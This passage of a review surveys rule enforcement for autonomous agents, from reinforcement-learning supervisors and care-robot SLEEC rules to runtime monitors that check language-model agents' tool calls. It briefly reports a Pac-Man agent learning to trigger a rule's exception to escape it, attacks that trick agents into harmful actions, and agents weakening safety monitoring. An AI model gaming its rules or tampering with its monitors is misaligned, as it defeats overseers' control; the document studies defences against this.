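Neufeld's later paper, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), uses the supervisor during training to determine which actions deserve a penalty, so nobody has to assign penalties by hand. As Alcaraz describes the approach, the agent learns, for each action in each situation, how much reward and how many violations to expect from then on. It then picks the most rewarding of the actions with the fewest expected violations.

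This addresses both weaknesses that Alcaraz names. On W2 at minute 3, a fully trained robot would predict a violation if it went on to W3 and none if it turned back, so it would turn back. If it were on W2 at minute 5 anyway, it would head for the exit, because every other move leads to more minutes in the ward. The robot needs no prebuilt model of the hospital and, unlike a step-by-step filter, it can accept a small violation now to avoid a larger one later.

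An agent that learns to predict violations is no longer guaranteed to follow the rules. It has to break rules to learn what leads to violations, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a hospital ward. Its predictions may be wrong in situations it has rarely met, and new rules require more training. Running a shield or supervisor alongside the trained policy would restore a check on each action, and the check would seldom have to block anything.

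Another version uses "restraining bolts", named after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns to follow, as far as possible, rules that an outside authority writes in temporal logic. The rules can refer to features of the world that the agent itself does not use. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts this to legal and social norms by having the agent minimise penalties for violations, and demonstrates it on exceptions, deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations.

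An agent that trains with the rules can also learn to get around them, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. One version of the vegan rule stopped applying for the rest of the game once Pac-Man ate a ghost. He broke it 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 under the ordinary rule. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the policy learned, from the extra points, to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The rise in violations is small enough to be chance, but the incentive is real, and designers should expect a learner to find any exception it can trigger itself.

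### Agents that check themselves

A supervisor outside the agent receives only the situation and the possible actions. Costantini wants the agent to examine its own goals and plans as well. She is concerned with logic-based agents that acquire new knowledge as they work and may form goals their designers never intended.

Her agents carry two kinds of check. Meta-rules, which are rules about the agent's own rules and reactions, can stop a reaction that is improper in the current context. Temporal constraints cover longer stretches of behaviour, and the agent evaluates them when needed or at a frequency that the designer sets. A constraint can specify:

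- events that have to happen before the check applies;
- a property that must then hold during some interval;
- later events that would make the property irrelevant;
- a repair if the property fails.

The repair may be an ordinary action, or it may change the agent itself, for example by replacing a faulty component. In the hospital, a constraint could require that whenever the robot adopts the goal of fetching a parcel, it has time to leave the ward before the deadline. If it doesn't have time, the repair is to drop the goal. This would keep the robot from setting out for W3 without anyone having to solve a game in advance, but someone would still have to think of the constraint.

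A self-check only works if the agent has goals and plans that a rule can refer to. A BDI agent has them, but the policy that Pac-Man learned is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to a ghost, and it contains no goal of eating ghosts for a self-check to find. A self-check is also less independent than an outside supervisor because it uses the agent's own beliefs, so a false belief about the time would cause errors in both the plan and the check. Costantini's agents can also learn new rules of behaviour and modify themselves, so a designer would need to prevent them from changing some of the checks. She presents her method as a complement to restraining bolts.

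## A rule enforcer for a care robot

Neufeld and colleagues invented the vegan rule to test a supervisor, so it didn't matter whether anyone agreed with it. But a robot that looks after patients needs rules that the people around it can accept. Many of these come from medical practice or good manners rather than statute. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are a format for writing them down.

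Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use an example from a nursing home:

- IF the user asks the robot to open the curtains, THEN it opens them,
- UNLESS the user is undressed, IN WHICH CASE it leaves them closed and explains why,
- UNLESS the user is highly distressed, IN WHICH CASE it opens them.

The first line is the default, and each "unless" adds an exception with its own instruction. The format needs "in which case" to introduce that instruction, because "unless" only says when the default doesn't apply. For example, "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" requires the robot to open them if the user is dressed, but strictly speaking does not specify what it should do if the user is undressed.

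### Drawing up the rules

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for writing the robot's rules. Developers first list what the robot can sense and do. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, regulators, developers and users then choose the principles that matter for its job, such as respect for the user's autonomy. A robot cannot detect autonomy, so the group chooses a stand-in that the robot can detect, such as whether the user agrees to a call for help, and writes a rule about that. If the rule needs an ability that the robot lacks, the developers add it or the group reconsiders. If the group never finds a workable combination of rules and abilities, the project stops, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

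Their example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

- If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.
- If a person is on the floor, the robot calls within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it makes no call for four minutes.

A model checker finds that these rules can conflict. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the first rule requires a call by minute three but the second forbids one until minute four. Another tool, which checks whether the rules still let the robot do its job, finds that the second rule also holds back the call when a person is unconscious and cannot assent. This problem is worse because that person needs the call most.

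Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute and apply it only to people who respond when the robot speaks to them, so the robot needs a way to check for a response. Both repairs work, but the first means that after one minute the rule no longer stops the robot from calling for help against the wishes of someone who is fully alert. The tools can find a conflict between rules, but the stakeholders have to decide which rule should take priority.

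The engineers also check a model of the robot's software against the rules before deployment. In one design, when the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, the robot continued that task before responding. The model checker found a run in which the call for help came after five minutes instead of four, so the engineers had to change the design.

### Running the rules beside the robot

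*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, which enforces such rules while a robot works. In its scenario, a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre helps patients with diabetes keep to an exercise programme and a diet. A smartwatch sends the robot each patient's heart rate, activity and glucose trend. Under one of the robot's nine rules, it shares a patient's data on request if the patient has consented and the person asking is authorised. Otherwise, it refuses and explains why. Under another, a patient who asks for food between meals has to wait unless their glucose is low, in which case the robot brings an approved snack and informs the nurse.

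The team translates the rules into an abstract state machine, a formal model that they can both analyse and run. Bremner and colleagues, by contrast, had to verify a translation of their program.

Before the robot uses the rules, analysis tools check for rules that can never apply and for rules that set the same output to two different values. The team also declares which actions exclude each other, such as opening and closing the door, and runs the model on random inputs to see whether it ever requires two such actions together. This second check finds only declared conflicts, and random inputs may miss some of those.

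During operation, the enforcer works in a loop:

1. A monitor reads the robot's sensors and converts the readings into the conditions that the rules mention. A room counts as "too warm", for example, at 26 °C.
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs the model for one step to work out which obligations apply.
3. An executor turns the obligations into tasks, and the robot carries them out ahead of anything it had already planned.

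Arkin's governor mainly blocks actions, while SLEEC@run.time mostly adds actions that obligations require. SLEEC@run.time depends on the robot's own software to perform them, and the robot must first reach a state in which it can safely switch tasks. If that software finished an errand before switching, it would delay the obligation, as happened with the home robot's call for help.

Engineers can replace the rules without stopping the robot. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts revise a rule and engineers then upload a new model to the running enforcer, leaving the rest of the robot's software unchanged. This makes it easy to adapt the robot to a different ward or patient, but it also gives the hackers who worried Vanderelst and Winfield another way to change what the robot does. Engineers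 must repeat the analysis for every new set of rules. Calinescu and colleagues list as an open problem how a robot could adapt to a new user's norms during operation and keep the guarantees from its development.

### What the tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases by giving random values to the conditions in the nine rules. For each case they worked out in advance which obligations should follow under their reading of the rules. The enforcer returned the expected obligations every time.

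These tests simulated the robot's perceptions so that errors in perception would not affect the results. A program on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, supplied the conditions in place of its sensors and recorded the resulting tasks, while the enforcer ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi. On average, an obligation arrived 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and 99% arrived within 93 milliseconds. Executing the formal model took only 1.68 milliseconds of the delay. The delay is negligible for a robot that reminds people to eat, though it does not include the time the robot needs to act.

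To test how the method scales, the team built 110 artificial rule sets with up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule. A clause is a default or an exception. The time to execute the model grew almost with the square of the number of clauses, but sets of about 300 clauses took less than 300 milliseconds. The rehabilitation robot's rule set has 23 clauses, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

The team also tried one rule on a humanoid robot, ARI. ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed, which showed that the enforcer can trigger actions on a real robot. The paper does not explain how ARI detected the rule's conditions. The prototype also did not implement time limits, so it could not enforce a rule such as "wake the patient within five minutes, otherwise alert the nurse".

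Four academics in computing-related fields, all of whom had published work on SLEEC rules, reviewed the rules in interviews. They found the rules generally correct and suggested several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about whether the rule on data sharing protects autonomy or just reflects the law. The team interviewed no patients or rehabilitation staff, who would be better placed to judge what the robot should do in an exercise session.

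### The patient with an injured knee

Rule S2 governs the pauses in an exercise session:

- IF the patient is not exercising (C₀), THEN show the next exercise after one minute (O₀),
- UNLESS the patient did fewer repetitions than expected (C₁), IN WHICH CASE encourage the patient (O₁),
- UNLESS the robot has already encouraged the patient (C₂), IN WHICH CASE ask on the screen how to go on (O₂),
- UNLESS the exercises have caused physical problems (C₃), IN WHICH CASE suspend the session and alert the nurse (O₃).

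The published encoding turns a rule of this form into a series of tests, of which only one can succeed:

- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ → O₂
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ → O₃

If a patient completes all the repetitions but injures a knee on the last one, C₁ is false, so the first line applies and the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. The enforcer never reaches C₃. A patient who stops early because of the knee gets encouragement first. The robot alerts the nurse only if the patient has fallen short, has already had encouragement and has a physical problem. De Sanctis and colleagues do not report the case of a patient who finishes injured, but it follows from their encoding.

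They do defend the order of the exceptions. They want the robot to respond proportionately, without interrupting the session unnecessarily, and to distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem. They add that handling severe physical problems belongs in the robot's main program, outside the SLEEC rules.

That division of labour is sensible for a patient who collapses, but an injured knee may not count as severe, and the team explains the rule as providing a nurse for "any physical problems". The robot also carries out obligations before tasks it has already planned, so the instruction to show the next exercise could displace a call to the nurse that the main program had scheduled. The engineers would have to exempt emergencies, and the team does not mention such an exemption in the published design.

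The 750 random cases very probably included patients who had done all their repetitions and had physical problems. The enforcer would have passed those tests, because "show the next exercise" was the expected answer under the team's reading. The tests are good evidence that the enforcer applies the rules as the team understands them, but they cannot reveal a bad rule, because the expected answers come from those same rules.

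Another rule seems to contain a mistake. If a patient who values privacy is about to train in a room that is too warm, the robot asks for permission to keep the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Taken literally, this rule lets the robot ask only if it has already asked, so it never asks, and the session does not start while the room stays too warm. The team presumably meant "unless it has already asked". Three of the four experts had helped revise this rule.

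### Two readings of "unless"

What happens to the patient with the injured knee depends on where the brackets go. Troquard and colleagues, whose logic SLEEC@run.time follows, read a rule with two exceptions as

O₀ unless C₁ in which case (O₁ unless C₂ in which case O₂),

so that each exception qualifies only the one before it. In a footnote they mention an alternative:

(O₀ unless C₁ in which case O₁) unless C₂ in which case O₂.

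Here the last exception overrides everything before it. The SLEEC language that Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* works this way, and tests the last exception first. The two readings give different results for rule S2:

| Patient between exercises | Each exception qualifies the one before | The last exception that applies wins |
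|---|---|---|
| Did all repetitions, has a physical problem | show the next exercise | alert the nurse |
| Fell short, has had no encouragement, has a physical problem | encourage the patient | alert the nurse |
| Fell short despite encouragement, has a physical problem | alert the nurse | alert the nurse |
| Finished after encouragement, has no physical problem | show the next exercise | ask how to go on |

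The second reading protects injured patients better but handles the last case badly, because a patient who has responded to encouragement should move on. A separate rule for physical problems that also cancels the next exercise would be safer and would work under either reading.

The curtain example hides the difference. Its default and its last exception both open the curtains, so the two readings agree in every case.

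Getir Yaman and colleagues and De Sanctis and colleagues both use a firefighting drone as an example, but they interpret its rule differently. When the drone's camera starts, it must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C, in which case the rule requires nothing. Suppose a fire has raised the temperature above 35 °C and nobody is nearby. Under Getir Yaman and colleagues' semantics, the drone need not do anything. Under De Sanctis and colleagues' encoding, it must sound the alarm. An engineer who verified the drone with one group's tools and enforced the rule with the other's could therefore get behaviour that the verification didn't cover.

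In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) recommend replacing "unless" with explicit "if, then, else" statements. That would remove the ambiguity, but the lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists who helped design the York language strongly preferred "unless" because they found it easier to read. A tool could keep the wording they like and show them a table of outcomes for each rule, so they can check whether the computer interprets the rule as they do.

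Assadi and Inverardi also deal with vague conditions such as "undressed" and "highly distressed". They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In their example, the user scores each kind of clothing and sets a threshold of 0.8 for being dressed. A T-shirt scores 0.4 and trousers 0.5, so together they pass, but the T-shirt alone does not. For distress, the robot would combine heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, adjusted for age. This captures more than a yes-or-no label, but the robot could mistake a patient who has just finished exercising for a distressed one, because both have a fast heartbeat.

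### Situations without a rule

De Sanctis and colleagues define the robot's state as ethically acceptable when it triggers none of its rules, assuming the rules are complete. They acknowledge that if the rules miss something, the robot could end up in an unacceptable state with no rule to correct it. The enforcer cannot detect this, and it does nothing when no rule applies, whether the situation is harmless or one that nobody foresaw.

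The nine rules already leave such a gap. Rule S2 applies only while the patient is not exercising, and no other rule covers an injury during exercise. If the patient complains of being tired, the robot offers encouragement, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. The main program may deal with the injury, but if it doesn't, the enforcer would not detect the failure.

Ferrando and colleagues could monitor assumptions such as "the mast opens on command" because a particular event would contradict them, but no sensor reading would contradict the assumption that a set of rules is complete. The tool that found the problem with the unconscious person can search for gaps in advance, but only by comparing the rules with a list of outcomes people have said they want to avoid. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva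 Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the SLEEC requirements from explicit human values, which might make it easier to notice a value that no rule protects.

Calinescu and colleagues recall Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances. They want formal criteria for when a set of rules is good enough, and better ways for stakeholders to settle conflicts between values, for example when transparency would reduce a user's privacy. They also suggest shared collections of rules for each type of application, because developers now have to work out what a principle such as human dignity requires every time they build a new robot. The nine rehabilitation rules that De Sanctis and colleagues released for reuse could go into such a collection once someone has corrected them.

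Other challenges on their list are technical. Engineers have to trace each abstract condition to something the robot senses or does, and recognising a person's intentions can take more computing power than a robot carries. The robot also has to handle different timescales, because it updates its sensor readings many times a second, while a person's consent may last for days or weeks. The rule on sharing medical data, for instance, does not specify how old a patient's consent can be before the robot has to ask again.

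The last challenge is a lack of shared expertise. Ethicists and lawyers sometimes propose rules that no robot can follow, while engineers overlook distinctions that matter to the people affected. Calinescu and colleagues want universities and professional bodies to teach each group the basics of the other's work.

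## Rule enforcement for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has far more possible actions than the Pac-Man policy, which chose among a handful of moves in a fixed maze. It can write any email, run any program and use whatever tools people have connected to it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the software around the model. The model proposes the next step, and the harness carries it out and returns the result.

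Language-model agents lack the features that made BDI agents checkable in advance. The model's decisions come from billions of numerical weights, which contain no plans for a model checker to follow. Nobody can list an agent's possible actions, because they consist of free text and code. An environment model would have to cover every mailbox, database and website the agent might meet. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, concludes that verifying a whole system containing a large language model in advance is currently impractical.

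The harness is easier to formalise. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that gives the tool's name and arguments, such as send_email(recipient, text, attachment). The call has no effect until the harness executes it, so a monitor in the harness can check it first. Rules can refer to the tool, its arguments and the data the call would change. The calls made in one run form a trace.

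In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) measured how many rules such checks can cover. In three sets of test tasks with written rules, ordinary software could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks. One airline agent could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken, because the rule against it appeared only in the model's instructions. The 74% figure applies to agents with a narrow job and precise rules. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks the team reviewed, 85% stated no requirements precise enough to verify.

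### Written rules in AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it is about to break and have it choose another action. The software plugs into LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, and evaluates the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

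The team tested hand-written rules on three agents:

- **A simulated household robot.** Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- **A driving system.** Apollo, which does not use a language model, complied with the law in every run of eight scenarios designed to make it break the law.
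- **A programming agent.** The team gave it 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of the unsafe code. The figure is 91% if we exclude two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the relevant fault. The team inspected the flagged programs, judged 17% of them harmless and let those run. They wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results are better evidence that AgentSpec can express such rules than that the rules would catch an unfamiliar hazard.

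OpenAI's o1, a language model, also wrote a set of rules. These caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the household robot, the paper gives 95.56% both as the share of risky cases caught and as the precision, which is the share of blocked cases that were really risky. It also reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of risky cases caught, so the lower figure is safer to rely on. One generated rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another did not cover the risk of putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

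AgentSpec does not prove anything about an agent's behavior before the agent runs. Its rule engine is ordinary code that applies a given rule the same way every time, but a condition such as "the object is fragile" is only as reliable as the function that tests it, which a person or a language model wrote. If the rule's response is to have the model reconsider, the model again chooses the action.

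### Predicting a violation in ProbGuard

A rule that checks the next action may react too late, as the normative supervisor did when the hospital robot took lawful steps into a dead end. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, gives the example of a household agent that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The agent must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each step is harmless, but the risk grows the longer the agent is away.

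ProbGuard estimates that risk from past runs. Developers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is one state. ProbGuard then counts how often one state followed another. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 times (17%). These frequencies make up a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

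From this chain, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If the probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the model's instructions. For instance, with θ = 0.9 and a probability of 0.86, ProbGuard would warn the agent before it left the kitchen. A shield would instead block any action that could make a violation unavoidable.

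The team tested both responses on simulated household tasks:

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The strictest setting is safe largely because the agent gets little done. Warnings preserve most of the agent's usefulness, but the model can ignore them.

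The team also tested ProbGuard on Apollo in seven driving scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, but the warning came less than a second ahead in three scenarios. With θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive, so its warnings did not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones.

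With enough recorded runs, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. This requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For the driving scenarios, a weaker version of the guarantee requires between 185 and 1,016. The team used 30 runs for each task or scenario and says this is too few, so the guarantee did not cover the monitors in the tests.

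Even with enough runs, the guarantee depends on the chosen facts capturing everything relevant to the risk. If a fire is much more likely with oil in the pan and no fact records the oil, the probabilities will be wrong. The probabilities are also specific to the agent that produced the runs, so a developer who switches to a new language model should record new runs.

### A proved policy in VeriGuard

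*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) proves before deployment that the monitor's code meets formal conditions. A user writes a rule in plain language, and a language model turns it into a Python function that allows or denies an action. The model also writes the formal conditions. It then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, or resolves them itself if no user is available.

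After automatic tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove the statement

{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, the conditions C_post hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises its work. Once the proof succeeds, the function checks each of the agent's actions before the harness executes it.

In one test of VeriGuard, an agent with access to ten databases of intensive-care patients had to refuse any question whose answer required data that the user's role did not permit. VeriGuard made the right decision every time with each of three language models, while an earlier set of hand-written rules was right 81% of the time. On a similar test for web-browsing agents, VeriGuard was right 95% to 97% of the time.

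A third test used attacks that try to trick an agent into harmful actions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 52% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. However, a language model that judged each action also stopped them all, and so did VeriGuard before the team added the proof step, so these figures can't be used to measure what the proof contributes. VeriGuard did let the agent complete more of its tasks, 63% compared with 40% under the simple judge. Advice alone was less effective at stopping attacks, as 12% succeeded when VeriGuard only told the agent about the violation and asked for a new plan.

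The proof shows that the function gives the answer its formal conditions require for every input that meets C_pre. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover whether those conditions match what the user meant, and say that the user has to check them.

While the agent runs, a language model also reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. In an example of this step from the instructions for writing policies, the text gives one recipient's email address and only the name of another, but the expected output lists addresses for both. If the model guessed the wrong address, even a verified function would return a result for the wrong person.

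### From a sentence to a blocked call

Suppose a hospital gives its office assistant the rule "Do not send a patient's record to anyone without the patient's consent." This is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by blocking calls. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a template for such rules, in which a risky action requires an earlier approval. Writing ⧫ for "at some earlier moment", the hospital's rule becomes

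□ ∀p ∀r ( send(p, r) → ⧫ consent(p, r) ).

Whenever the agent sends the record of patient p to recipient r, p must already have agreed that r may have it. The monitor would apply the rule like this:

1. A nurse asks the assistant to send a patient's test results to the doctor at her workplace.
2. The model produces the call send_email(company doctor, "Results attached", record 4471).
3. The monitor identifies the patient and the recipient from the arguments and searches the hospital's consent register. The patient has agreed to share her record only with her family doctor.
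4. Executing the call would make the formula false, so the harness does not execute it. It returns the reason to the model, which can tell the nurse that consent is missing.

If the programmer leaves out p and r in the translation and writes □(send → ⧫ consent), the email goes through, because one patient's consent permits the assistant to send everyone's records. The general-purpose rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested have the same weakness, since any earlier approval in the same run satisfies them. The team recommends tying each approval to a specific object and a time limit. The hospital's formula has no time limit, so it would accept a consent form that is ten years old or that the patient has since withdrawn. It also has no exception for emergencies, an omission similar to those in the care robot's rules.

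Somebody also has to decide which tool calls count as "send" and "consent". Kekatos and colleagues sorted calls by keywords in the tools' names, and at first their software mistook some read-only calls for approvals. With a mapping like that, opening a blank consent form could count as consent. In *AgentLTL* (2026), developers write rules directly in terms of tools and their arguments, which avoids an automatic translation from prose. A developer could still forget that the assistant can paste a record into the body of an email or share a link to it.

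Even with a correct formula, a monitor can miss violations if it lacks the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to share a folder of welcome documents with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", contains confidential staffing plans that the personnel department has stored there temporarily. Nothing in the file's name or the request reveals this, so the assistant shares the file.

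In tests on 60 cases of this kind, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke the organisation's rules in 95% of runs. Adding the general rules to their instructions reduced this to 41%, but the models still had no information about which files and people the rules applied to, and a more capable model would lack it too.

Wu and Gong's monitor, Sentinel, keeps a graph of the organisation's people, documents and projects. It applies each proposed call to a copy of the graph and checks whether the result breaks any of seven conditions. It classified 93% of the runs correctly, compared with 69% for a simple filter that searched the visible text for sensitive content. Wu and Gong prove that Sentinel makes no errors if the graph is complete and the conditions are correct. The team had built a complete graph for the benchmark, but Sentinel still missed 12% of the violations, mostly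 because the conditions did not cover every case.

Sentinel also records what the agent has read. Suppose the hospital assistant opens the patient's record and, a few steps later, emails the company doctor a summary in its own words. The call has no attachment and may not contain the patient's number, so the monitor in the example would let it through. Sentinel would treat the email as containing information from everything the assistant had read in that session, and block it. This approach is cautious, and would also block an unrelated email to the same doctor.

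### False blocks, cost and coverage

Kekatos and colleagues measured false alarms by running five general rules over recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4o. The rules fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29%. The rate was 79% for banking tasks, because a banking assistant routinely moves money. The recordings contained no approvals, so a rule that required an earlier approval flagged every risky type of action. They consider these rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking.

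More specific checks do much better. Hong and colleagues found that agents violated enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules appeared only in the model's instructions. Exact checks on the tool calls eliminated those violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which used short Python checks on arguments and database records, also found that enforcement can raise task success. This is probably because a blocked call comes back with an explanation, so the agent can correct its mistake instead of finishing with a wrong result. The hospital's monitor would have this advantage only if it could search an up-to-date consent register.

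Exact checks are also fast and inexpensive. AgentSpec takes less than three milliseconds to evaluate a rule's conditions, while a programming agent's run takes about 25 seconds. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that its monitor changed the average running time of customer-service tasks by less than 7% and the language-model bill by less than 4%. Having a second language model judge each call takes more computation. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), each judgement used about 2,700 input tokens (words or parts of words) and 590 output tokens. The judge and two kinds of exact rules all decided 20 out of 20 cases correctly, but the team had designed the cases together with the rules, so this result is weak evidence of their accuracy elsewhere.

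A monitor checks only the calls that pass through it, and an agent that can run programs may be able to act in other ways. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measures what a monitor misses by comparing its log with the operating system's record of the agent's actions. It reports a trade-off between coverage and detail. A monitor placed among the tool calls can read their arguments but misses actions taken any other way. A monitor inside the operating system detects nearly every action but not its content, so it could record that the hospital's assistant had sent something but not whether it was a patient's record. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor, a requirement that is hard to dismiss after OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring.
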